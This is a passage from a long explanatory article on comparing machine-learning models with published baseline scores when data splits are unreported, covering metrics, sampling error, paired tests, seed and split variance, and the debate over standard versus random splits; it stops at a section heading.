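# Comparing a new model with published baselines whose data splits are unreported

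## What a data split is and why a published score cannot be read without it

A data split is the assignment of each example in a dataset to the training set, the validation set or the test set. Researchers fit a model to the training set, choose its settings with the validation set, and measure the finished model on the test set. The paper reports the test score, and later authors often print it beside the score of their own model. Many papers don't report which examples went into which set. A reader who sees 83% for the new model and 80% for the old one then cannot tell whether both were tested on the same examples.

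A clinic might have 1,000 messages from patients, each of which a nurse has marked urgent or routine. The mark is the label, the correct answer that a model must learn to predict. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. Researchers put 700 messages in the training set, 100 in the validation set and 200 in the test set. They fit the model to the 700 with several different settings, keep the version that does best on the 100, and test it once on the 200. The test score is a sound estimate of how the model would do on new messages only if nothing about the 200 influenced the earlier steps. Leakage is information from the test data that reaches the model or its designers before the final measurement.

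Researchers can assign messages to the training and test sets in several ways. A random split assigns them by chance, so a second draw gives different sets. A standard split is one fixed, published assignment meant for everyone who uses the dataset. A grouped split keeps all examples from one source together, so that no patient has messages in both the training set and the test set. In cross-validation, researchers split the data several times and test on a different part each time.

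*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation in machine learning, defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together indicate progress on a task. It observes that a new method is usually judged by its test score against prior work. The earlier or simpler method in that comparison is the baseline, and a claim that the new method beats earlier ones is an outperformance claim. Researchers can train or evaluate the baseline again on their own split, which gives a rerun baseline, or take its number from the earlier paper, which gives a copied score. Unreported splits cause problems mainly in comparisons with copied scores. Kolonin and Arinicheva (2025) make this kind of comparison in *Interpretable recognition of cognitive distortions in natural language texts*, using F1 scores from the literature, and reports on new language models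 often do the same with rivals' results.

### The common metrics

Suppose 40 of the clinic's 200 test messages are urgent and 160 are routine. The model flags 50 messages as urgent, and 30 of those are. It has therefore missed 10 urgent messages, raised 20 false alarms and correctly left 140 routine messages unflagged.

| Metric | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all test examples with the right prediction | (30 + 140) / 200 = 85% |
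| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are urgent | 30 / 50 = 0.60 |
| Recall | Share of urgent messages that the model flags | 30 / 40 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.667 |
| Macro F1 | F1 for each class, averaged with equal weight | (0.667 + 0.903) / 2 = 0.785 |

The 0.903 is the F1 for the routine class, calculated from a precision of 140/150 and a recall of 140/160. A model that labels every message routine would still reach 80% accuracy, but a macro F1 of only 0.44 (counting F1 as zero for the class it never predicts). Macro F1 is therefore a common choice when some classes are rare.

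### Four levels of disclosure

Papers differ in how fully they describe their splits, and these differences matter a good deal to anyone who wants to use the scores.

1. The exact examples. The authors publish a list of identifiers or a file for each set, or they name a standard split and its version. Anyone can then run another model on the same test set, count the classes in it and search it for copies of training examples.
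2. A procedure with code and a seed. A seed is the starting number of a random-number generator, and the same code with the same seed repeats the same draw. A later researcher can rebuild the list if the data file has not changed in the meantime.
3. A bare ratio, such as 80/20. The reader learns the size of each set and nothing about its members.
4. Nothing. The paper names the dataset and gives a score.

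The condition that the data file is unchanged matters because datasets often change, as *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018) points out, so the description should include the version. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 22 highly cited papers. For five of them, the dataset online did not match the one in the paper, and the team reproduced none of those five.

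A split ratio gives the size of the test set but doesn't identify the examples in it. With 1,000 messages, an 80/20 split puts 200 in the test set, and there are more than 10^215 ways to choose them. The reader also has to guess whether the 80% includes a validation set and whether each patient's data stayed on one side of the split. "Ten-fold cross-validation" is about as informative. Every example is in a test set once, so the reader knows the overall make-up of the test data but not which examples were in each fold (one of the ten parts). *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, asks authors to report the seed, the fold identifiers and the identifier used for grouping, and it counts folds that nobody can reconstruct as a reporting failure.

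### What an observed gap is made of

The difference between two published scores is a sum of several things:

> observed gap = real difference between the methods
> + chance in the test set
> + chance in training
> + difference in training size
> + difference in test composition
> + leakage or tuning on the test set

Each term is the new model's share minus the baseline's, so a positive term favours the new model. The real difference is the one that would remain if both methods trained on the same number of examples from the same population, and if researchers averaged over many training runs and tested both methods on an unlimited supply of unused examples.

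Chance in the test set is sampling error, the part of a score that depends on which examples are in the test set. Chance in training covers the model's random starting values, the order of the training examples, and which examples landed in the training set. Training size matters because a model trained on 900 messages has an advantage over one trained on 700. Test composition also affects the score. If the clinic's test set held 80 urgent and 120 routine messages, the same model with the same error rate on each class would have an F1 of 0.77 on urgent messages instead of 0.67. The last term covers such things as having one patient's messages on both sides of the split, or choosing settings by looking at the test score.

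The sum is exact because it starts from the ideal comparison and changes one condition at a time until it reaches the two published scores. The order of the changes can shift points from one term to another, since a method that needs a lot of data also gains more from a larger training set, so some terms have no single true value. The sum also assumes that both papers compute the metric in the same way, which is not always true. Liao and colleagues report that in machine translation, undocumented choices in computing the standard BLEU score can move it by as much as 1.8 points, while first and second place on one dataset were 0.14 apart.

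Here are three invented histories behind the same three-point gap:

| Term, in percentage points | Gap created | Gap enlarged | Gap partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | 0.0 | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| Chance in the test set | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance in training | +0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Difference in training size | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Difference in test composition | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
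| Leakage or tuning on the test set | 0.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Observed gap | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |

In the last column, the baseline was tuned on its test set, so its copied score makes a much better new method look only slightly better. A reader who has the two scores but doesn't know the splits sees only the bottom row. They can't work out the first term because they don't know the others.

Each detail a paper reports about its split helps the reader explain more of the difference between two scores. The split ratio and the size of the dataset show how many more examples one model was trained on than the other, though not how many points those examples are worth. They also let the reader estimate how large the sampling error is likely to be. If the paper lists the exact examples in each set, researchers testing a new model can use the same sets, which removes the differences in training size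 and test composition. The reader still can't tell how much of the difference comes from tuning on the test set, because the list doesn't show how often the baseline's authors looked at the test score before they settled on a model.

### Early rules, and two requirements they kept apart

Prechelt (1994) addressed this problem in *Proben1*, which published 15 datasets for testing neural networks together with rules for using them. The public archives of the time rarely fixed a division into training and test data and never set aside a validation set. Prechelt asked authors to state exactly which examples they used for each set, because the set sizes alone were not enough. The extreme case in the report is a two-class problem whose training data happen to contain only one class. Percentages do not always determine even the sizes. Proben1 used 50% of each dataset for training and 25% each for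 validation and testing, but a quarter of the 214 examples in its glass dataset is 53.5. Each data file therefore listed the three counts in its header and fixed the order of the examples, so the name "glass1" in a paper was enough to identify every member of every set.

Prechelt, judging from experience rather than from a count, called imprecise partitions "probably the most frequent (and the worst) obstacle" to reproducing and comparing neural-network results.

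In *On Comparing Classifiers*, Salzberg (1997) observed that researchers were repeatedly testing their algorithms on the same few public datasets. An earlier survey had found as many as 75 different published accuracy figures for some of these datasets, and with so many attempts, some apparent wins would be accidents. A published algorithm might also have been tuned on the same public data, and a later author had no way to know how much. Salzberg was more worried about reuse and tuning than about missing splits, but the warning applies directly to copied scores, because even a perfectly described split does not show how much tuning was done. Salzberg recommended running both classifiers on the same test examples and counting the cases where only one of them is right. This paired comparison needs example-by-example results, which a single copied score does not contain.

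Prechelt (1995), in *Some Notes on Neural Learning Algorithm Benchmarking*, listed reproducibility and comparability as separate requirements, though they are easy to confuse. Gundersen and Kjensmo define a result as reproducible if an independent team can get the same result with the same method, using the original team's documentation. Two results are comparable if they measure the same thing. Results can have either property without the other. If two groups release their code, seeds and lists of examples, but each drew its own random split, anyone can reproduce both scores, but the gap between them still reflects differences in the splits as well as the methods. If two groups use the same standard split but release no code, outsiders may be unable to reproduce either score, but both scores refer to the same test examples and the same training data.

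A result can also be reproduced in a looser sense without becoming comparable. Gundersen and Kjensmo give their highest degree of generality to a result that holds up with new code on different data. Such a result is good evidence for the method, but it does not give later authors a score to compare with their own. An exact split helps with both reproduction and comparison, which is some reason to ask for it first. According to Prechelt, results from two articles on the same dataset were mostly not comparable in 1995, because the data encoding or the partition differed or was undefined.

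### How often papers document their splits

The first broad figures come from Gundersen and Kjensmo's survey of 400 papers from two large AI conferences in the mid-2010s, 325 of them empirical. They held that full reproduction requires knowing both how the data was split and which examples are in each set. No paper documented everything on their list of requirements, and the average paper documented about a quarter of it. A later team relabelled the same 325 papers using a single yes-or-no question about splits, and 126 (39%) passed.

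In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with open datasets rose from 68% to 91%. Documentation of data splits improved much less. Its fitted trend rose by 2.19 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2018, but by only 0.41 points a year from 2019 to 2024. These trends imply a gain of about nine points over the first period and two over the second.

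The slowdown began in the year NeurIPS introduced the first reproducibility checklist among the five conferences. Documentation of splits improved faster at NeurIPS afterwards. At the other four, the trend was downward after each conference adopted its own checklist or guideline. However, two of those documents (at AAAI and ICLR) did not ask about splits, and the later trends each rest on two to four years of data. This evidence is too weak to blame the checklists, but they do not seem to have fixed the problem either.

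Coakley and colleagues checked the language model's readings against 160 papers they had labelled by hand. On splits the model had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.80, among its weaker results. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in a total, so the model would count about 96 papers for every 100 that documented a split. The definition of documentation is a bigger limitation. A bare percentage or the words "5-fold cross-validation" counted, so the audit measures how many papers reach the third level of disclosure or better. The share that identifies the exact examples must be smaller, possibly much smaller. The audit also undercounts in one respect, because the model read only the text of each paper and missed splits given only in a code repository.

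There is also a little evidence that results are harder to reproduce when the split is unreported. Four of the 22 papers in the replication study by Gundersen and colleagues did not describe how the data were partitioned, and the team reproduced none of the four, even in part. Half of the 22 attempts failed. If the four papers were a random draw from the 22, all of them would be among the 11 failures about 4.5% of the time (330 of 7,315 possible sets of four). But the team recorded 20 kinds of problem, and with that many, one or two could coincide with failure by chance. They also spent at most 40 hours on each paper, so some of the failures may be due more to the time limit than to the missing split.

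## How large a gap can arise by chance in a test set of a given size

Statisticians estimate the sampling error for a test set of a given size by treating the set as a random sample from a much larger population, such as all the messages a clinic could receive. They then work out how much the same model's score would vary across test sets of that size drawn from the population.

### Two models tested on separate samples

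Give each test example a score of 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it gets it wrong, so that the average score is the accuracy. Let p be the model's accuracy over the whole population. The mean of a single score is p, and so is the mean of its square, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

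> standard error of an accuracy = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The true accuracy, p, is unknown, so the reader uses the published accuracy instead. About 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of p, a distance called the 95% margin. The clinic's model got 85% of 200 messages right, so its standard error is 2.5 percentage points and its 95% margin is 4.9 points.

When researchers test two models on separate samples, the two sampling errors are independent and their variances add:

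> standard error of the gap = √( p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂ )

For scores of 83% and 80% on 200 messages each, the margin of error for the gap is 7.6 points, so two equally good models could easily score three points apart.

Suppose two groups each set aside a fifth of a dataset of 2,530 texts, so each has a test set of 506. The baseline has an accuracy of 0.61 and the new model 0.65. The variances are 0.61 × 0.39 / 506 = 0.000470 and 0.65 × 0.35 / 506 = 0.000450. They add up to 0.000920, so the standard error of the gap is 0.0303 and the margin is 1.96 × 0.0303 = 0.059, or about 6 points. The gap of 4 points is well inside that margin, so it could have arisen by chance.

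If the earlier paper doesn't give the size of its test set, the reader can only calculate the margin for a range of assumed sizes. If the baseline was tested on 100 texts, the margin grows to 10.4 points, and using a larger test set for the new model can't remove the baseline's sampling error. If the baseline was tested on an unlimited number of texts, the margin would still be 4.2 points because of the new model's own sampling error.

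### Two models tested on the same examples

The gap that can arise by chance is usually smaller when both models are tested on the same examples. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. The ten-point gap is stronger evidence that one student is better if both took the same exam.

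To derive the paired standard error, subtract the baseline's score from the new model's on each example. The result is +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Let b and c be the shares of examples with +1 and −1. The mean of these differences is b − c, which is the gap g. The mean of their squares is b + c, the share of examples on which exactly one model is right. Call this share the disagreement, d. The variance of a single difference is then d − g², and

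> paired standard error of the gap = √( (d − g²) / n )

In the example with 506 texts, if only the new model is right on 12% of the texts and only the baseline on 8%, the two disagree on 20%. The margin is then 1.96 × √((0.20 − 0.0016) / 506) = 0.039, or 3.9 points. The observed gap of 4 points now lies just outside it.

The result is very close to the threshold for significance, though. Rounded to whole texts, the new model alone would be right on about 61 and the baseline alone on about 41. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, squares the difference between these counts and divides by their sum. This gives 400 / 102 = 3.92, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. An exact calculation, which treats the 102 disagreements as fair coin tosses, gives a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time, which would not be significant.

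The two published accuracies don't determine how often the models disagree. They could disagree on as few as 4% of the texts, if the new model is right wherever the baseline is, or as many as 74%, if they never fail on the same text. The margin would be 1.7 points at the low end and 7.5 at the high end. If the models' successes were independent, they would disagree on 47% of the texts, and the paired formula would give the same 5.9-point margin as the formula for separate test sets.

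Wang derives a rule of thumb from more than 100,000 pairs of language models: the paired standard error of a gap is about as large as the standard error of one model's accuracy. For the 506 texts, this implies a disagreement of about 24%, above the break-even point of 21%, and a margin of 4.2 points, so the gap would fall just short. However, the rule comes from language models of similar ability, which tend to get the same questions wrong. A new classifier and a much older method may well share fewer errors.

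This table gives 95% margins in percentage points, assuming accuracies near 80% and a small gap between the models. When the test sets are separate, each model has its own set of the given size.

| Test examples | One accuracy | Gap, separate test sets | Gap, same test set, 20% disagreement | Gap, same test set, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
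| 500 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Researchers can't make the paired comparison with a score copied from an unknown test set, because they don't know which examples the two models share or which of those each model got right. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) likewise notes that, in research on inferring a writer's first language from text in another language, reliable tests for comparing two classifiers need a common test set.

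Two random fifths of the dataset in the example would share about 101 of their 506 texts, which with 20% disagreement would lower the margin from 5.9 points to 5.6. Without the list of test examples, the reader can't reduce it further. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that the formula for separate samples works for two independently reported scores even if the groups used different random subsets of the questions, so the comparison is valid, though weaker than one on a shared test set.

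All these formulas assume that the test examples are independent, which often fails when several of them come from one source. Miller reports an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 points. Allowing for related questions roughly tripled it, to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. The clinic would face the same problem if its 200 test messages came from 30 patients. A reader who knew the number of messages but not the number of patients would underestimate the margin.

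### What this means for published claims

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. There were 126 papers on classification (assigning an image to a category) and 221 on segmentation (outlining a structure such as a tumour). More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a test of whether the difference was statistically significant.

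The median test set had 500 images in classification and 62 in segmentation. The median gain of the best method over the runner-up was one percentage point of accuracy in classification and 0.01 on the Dice score in segmentation. The Dice score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model's outline overlaps with an expert's.

The team wanted to find the probability of a false claim, meaning the probability that the runner-up is at least as good as the winner, given the reported results. This depends on how much the two models' successes overlap, which the papers rarely report. The team calls this overlap model congruence. In classification, it is the share of images that both models get right.

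Subtracting the congruence from each model's accuracy gives the share of texts that only that model gets right. In the example with 506 texts, a disagreement of 20% corresponds to a congruence of 0.53. Only the winner is right on 0.65 − 0.53 = 12% of the texts, and only the runner-up on 0.61 − 0.53 = 8%. The method starts by assuming that all combinations of true shares are equally likely, then uses the observed counts to determine which are plausible. A computer draws many of these plausible combinations at random, and the probability of a false claim is the fraction of draws in which the runner-up's share is at least as large as the winner's. This probability is about 2% here, but it rises to 9% with a congruence of 0.40, which unrelated models would have.

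In segmentation, each image has a graded score, so congruence is the correlation between the two models' scores across images. The calculation resembles a paired t-test, with the standard deviation of the differences calculated from that correlation and the standard deviation of each model's scores.

By this method, 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers had a false-claim probability above 5%. The probability was above 30% for 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. The team estimates that to bring it below 5% for a gain of 0.01, a classification paper needs a test set at least 8 times the median, or about 4,000 images, and a segmentation paper needs one 10 times the median, or about 620. The classification estimate depends heavily on how often the two models disagree. By the paired formula, a one-point gain needs about 2,700 images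 if they disagree on 10% of them, and 5,400 if they disagree on 20%.

These percentages count claims that chance could explain, not claims shown to be false. Of the 347 papers, only 43 on classification and 131 on segmentation had a separate test set of known size and reported the right metric for at least two methods, so the 86% is 37 of the 43 classification papers.

A bigger limitation is that the team took the congruence from other data. For classification, they ran five model designs on 12 medical imaging tasks and used the median, 0.67. For segmentation, they used the results of 19 methods in an earlier competition, where the median correlation was also 0.67, and they estimated missing standard deviations. Their conclusion held when they repeated the analysis with the lower and upper quartiles (0.47 and 0.83 for classification).

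That check is weaker than it looks for very accurate classifiers. Two models with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.94 must both be right on at least 89% of the images. The team replaced any impossible congruence with the nearest possible value, so for this pair 0.47, 0.67 and 0.83 would all become 0.89. The models would then never fail on the same image and would disagree on 11% of the images, the most they could. On 500 images, the false-claim probability would be about 25%. If they disagreed on only 4% of the images, it would be about 13%. The method therefore probably overstates the risk for such papers, but in this case the risk would still be above 5%.

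The estimate also leaves out chance in training, which has the opposite effect. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, broadly reproduced the original results, then added variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed, assuming a standard deviation of one point for each method. Seeds alone would then typically make two methods differ by 1.4 points, so a one-point gain would have a false-claim probability of about 24% even on an unlimited test set. The one-point standard deviation comes from studies with fewer than 200 test images each, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger test sets. Redrawing the whole split adds further variation.

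### Statistical power and exaggerated winners

A comparison on a small test set can also fail to detect a real gap. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%. If the new model in the 506-text example really is 4 points better, a comparison on separate test sets has a power of only 26%. On the same test set, with 20% disagreement, the power is about 52%. Reaching 80% would require about 2,300 texts in each of two separate test sets, or about 970 in a shared one. A gap within the margin is therefore poor evidence that two methods are equally good.

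When a test has low power, the gaps that reach significance tend to exaggerate the real gain. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, worked through a case with 500 test examples, a real gain of 2 points and 10% disagreement between the models. The power is about 25%. A gap must reach about 2.8 points to be significant, so the 2-point gain passes only when chance inflates it. On average, the significant results exaggerate the real gain by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 examples, the power is nearly 80% and the factor drops to 1.1. If researchers mostly publish significant gains, many of the published gains on small benchmarks will be inflated.

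Card and colleagues found that this was a practical problem for GLUE, then a widely used collection of language tasks. Its MRPC task had 1,725 test examples. A new model had to beat the best model of the time by about 1.6 points for a paired comparison to have 80% power, or by 2.4 points for a comparison on separate samples. Papers that claimed a new record on MRPC had improved on their baselines by an average of 0.6 points.

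Choosing the best of many models exaggerates its score, even if nobody applies a significance test. The top-ranked model is probably good, but it was probably also lucky with the test examples. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect, known as the winner's curse, on 14 language-model benchmarks. They drew many smaller samples of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on every sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled this excess to the full number of tasks and subtracted it from the published top score.

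The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest, 3.86 and 3.07, were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, the correction was 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 increases in its top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Xu and colleagues checked the method by picking winners on one half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. At the top rank, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

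The winner's curse can bias a comparison with a copied score in either direction. Authors often copy the best published result, which is likely to have been raised by chance. If they test their own model on different examples, its score won't get the same boost, and a real improvement may look smaller or disappear. But the new score is inflated too if the authors tried several versions and reported only the best.

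Making more comparisons also raises the chance of at least one false alarm. Six models form 15 pairs, and 15 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 54% chance of producing at least one. The true figure is somewhat lower because tests that share models aren't independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six language models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both a paired analysis and a correction for the number of comparisons.

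### When the usual error bars fail

The factor of 1.96 comes from treating the average score as normally distributed. This is a good approximation for large test sets but not for small ones, especially when the accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how the approximation fails. If a model gets all of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known exactly. If it gets 19 right, the 95% interval runs from 85% to 105%.

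The problem is milder in less extreme cases but doesn't go away. In simulations with 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, built by resampling the test examples, were also too narrow.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that possible accuracy, not the observed one. It runs from 84% to 100% for 20 right answers out of 20, and from 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. With 506 texts and an accuracy of 0.61, it differs from the ordinary interval by no more than 0.1 percentage points, so the earlier calculations stand. The Bayesian method can compare two published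 accuracies without example-by-example results. It simulates plausible true accuracies for each model and takes the difference, using only the number of right answers and the size of each test set.

F1 is harder because it isn't an average over examples. Bowyer and colleagues compute reliable intervals for it from the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, but a reader can't use their method if a paper reports only the final F1. Macro F1 counts all classes equally, so its error also depends heavily on how few examples the rarest class has. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, a study of 24 imaging tasks, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found that reliable intervals took from a few dozen to several thousand cases, and that metrics averaged over classes needed more cases than metrics pooled over all examples. On the clinic's test set, for example, the model's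 accuracy has a margin of 4.9 points, but its 75% recall on urgent messages has a margin of about 13 points because it comes from just 40 messages.

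## How scores and rankings change when the data are split again

The usual error bar for a test score treats the trained model as fixed, so it covers only chance variation in the test examples. When researchers split a dataset again and retrain, the model changes too. Suppose the clinic's team redraws its 700 training, 100 validation and 200 test messages at random. On average, 210 of the training messages, 90 of the validation messages and 160 of the test messages will be new to their sets. With new validation messages, the team may also choose different settings.

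Changing only the random seed for training alters the model's starting values and the order of the training examples, but leaves all three sets the same. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, divide the resulting error into a part shared by every training run on a split and a part specific to one run. If the 200 test messages include many badly spelled ones that the method always gets wrong, every run's score drops by the same amount. Averaging over seeds shrinks only the run-specific part. If a method's training has no randomness, repeating runs doesn't reduce the error at all.

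The "±" after a published score may not include the error from sampling the test texts. Suppose a paper gives an accuracy of 61.0% ± 0.5 on 506 texts, where 0.5 is the standard deviation over five seeds. The standard error from sampling the texts is 2.2 points, more than four times the printed figure. Some code also uses one seed for both the split and the training, so a reader who copies the score needs to know whether "five seeds" means five runs on one split or five different splits.

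### How much of the variation comes from the split

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured each source of variation separately by training a model 200 times while changing only that source. They used five tasks: recognising objects in small photographs, outlining objects in larger ones, judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting whether a protein fragment binds to an immune-system molecule. They varied the data with the bootstrap, drawing a training set from the dataset with replacement and testing the model on the examples left out.

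Redrawing the data caused the most variance. The random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the training examples caused about as much as the weights. Half the variance still corresponds to 71% of the standard deviation, so the effect of the starting weights isn't negligible. The team also repeated the search for good settings 20 times, with up to 200 trials in each search. On average, this added about as much variance as the starting weights. These contributions aren't independent, so their sum doesn't give the total variance.

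On the three classification tasks, the spread in scores from redrawing the data was close to what the sampling error formula predicts for a test set of that size. Most of the split variation therefore seems to have come from the small number of test examples. A reader with a score copied from a paper can estimate much of this variation from the size of the test set, even if the paper used only one split.

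The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement on the same tasks. Bouthillier and colleagues then used the variances they had measured to simulate how often common ways of choosing a winner go wrong. The simplest way is to run each method once and declare a winner if the gap is as large as the average published improvement. This gave false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real differences worth detecting. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold cut false alarms to below 5% but missed about 90% of real differences, because most were smaller than the threshold.

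The team's own rule counts how often one method beats the other across many splits. It declares a winner if the count is too lopsided to be explained by chance and is compatible with a win rate of at least 75%. This rule gave about 5% false alarms and 30% misses. A score copied from a single run doesn't provide such a count, so a reader can only use something like the simplest rule.

Coakley and Gundersen later studied seed variation on a much larger scale in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), running 186 experiments on image classification and time-series forecasting, each with 100 seeds and a fixed split. ResNet20, a small image classifier, averaged 91.19% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs after 200 passes through the training data, and its best and worst runs were 1.18 percentage points apart. After ten passes, the gap was 11 points.

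If the ResNet20 scores are roughly normal, a range of 1.18 points over 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. The standard error from sampling CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is 0.28 points, so the seed matters nearly as much as the test set here. On 506 examples, sampling error would be far larger and the seed would matter relatively little. The split outweighs the seed most clearly on small datasets, where researchers also most often draw their own splits.

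Some seeds can also produce unusually bad runs. Coakley and Gundersen found an average of 2.8 such runs per 100 in forecasting, compared with 1.0 in image classification. Of the 94 sets of forecasting results they checked, 59 departed from a normal distribution. A mean and standard deviation from three or five runs won't show how often these bad runs occur.

### The dispute over standard and random splits

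A standard split removes this variation by giving everyone the same examples. But it is only one of many possible splits, and a method can win on it for reasons that don't carry over to others. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tested this with part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. They chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each presented as the best at the time. Three failed to compile or run, which left six.

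Researchers usually compare English taggers on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank collection, with fixed sections for training, validation and testing. On this standard split, Gorman and Bedrick reproduced the published ranking, and every difference between two taggers was statistically significant. They then drew 20 random splits, with 80% of the sentences for training and 10% each for validation and testing. They repeated both experiments on OntoNotes, which contains many of the same articles with new labels. The table compares each tagger with the next best.

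| Better tagger and its rival | Lead on the standard split, in points | Significant wins in 20 random splits, Penn Treebank | Significant wins in 20 random splits, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 0.68 | 20 | 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

Most of the ranking held, except for Stanford's lead over LAPOS, which was significant in only one of the 20 Penn Treebank splits. This could be partly because Gorman and Bedrick corrected for the number of tests, which made each random-split test stricter than the one on the standard split. But a stricter threshold can't explain why Stanford scored lower than LAPOS in two of the Penn Treebank splits and 14 of the OntoNotes splits. The size of a lead on the standard split was also a poor predictor of whether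 it would hold. On the Penn Treebank, leads of 0.07 and 0.08 points held, while one of 0.13 did not.

Gorman and Bedrick concluded that such a tagger was "overfit to the standard split", and they advised researchers to add tests on random splits. But the way the sentences were divided could also explain the result. The standard split keeps whole articles together, while the random splits scattered sentences from one article across the training and test sets, which may have left fewer unfamiliar words in the test sets. On the standard split, Stanford's lead was much larger on words absent from the training set (90.6% against 88.7%), so having fewer of these words would reduce its advantage. The two kinds of split would then measure different abilities, and neither result would be a mistake.

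*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) argues that random splits also give overly optimistic scores. For seven language tasks, the paper compares scores on random splits with scores on new samples of similar text, such as tweets from the following day or headlines from a later year. Most scores are given as the share of a guessing baseline's errors that the model removes. The model did better on the random splits than on the new samples in all seven tasks. In one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have been swapped, it removed 81% of the baseline's errors on random splits and 45% on new samples.

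Søgaard and colleagues also tried two deliberately difficult splits. One tested only on sentences longer than any in the training set, and the other made the test set as unlike the training set as possible. Scores were still too optimistic on five of the seven tasks with the first split and on four with the second. The researchers therefore recommended using several independently collected test sets, or difficult splits when those are not available.

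Their evidence that this affects rankings is weaker. On random splits, a tagger with an extra final layer that takes neighbouring labels into account scored 0.962, against 0.952 for the same tagger without it. On the new sample it scored lower, 0.927 against 0.930. This is a single reversal, on the only task for which the team accepts that differences between human annotators could explain the results. The basic objection is still sound, because twenty random splits of one newspaper's articles can show whether a result depends on the draw but not whether it holds for other kinds of text.

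Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, returned to the six taggers to estimate how likely it is that two of them are practically equivalent. They ran ten-fold cross-validation 20 times on each of the two collections, which gave 200 measurements per tagger and collection. They used these to fit a Bayesian model of the difference to expect between two taggers on a new dataset. They then drew 50,000 plausible versions of that model and counted how often the most probable outcome was a win for one tagger, a win for the other, or a difference too small to matter.

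Stanford and LAPOS were equivalent about 82% of the time. Flair, the newest tagger, beat NLP4J about 80% of the time. The first result depends on the threshold Szymański and Gorman chose. They treated two taggers as equivalent if they differed on fewer than 210 words in a test fold of about 117,000, or 0.18 points, which is more than Stanford's 0.13-point lead on the standard split. They took that threshold from earlier confidence intervals, and they recommend basing future thresholds on the differences between human annotators or on the error a later application can tolerate. Their estimates also assume that the two collections represent the texts people care about, although both consist of articles from the same newspaper.

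### Why cross-validation folds are not independent

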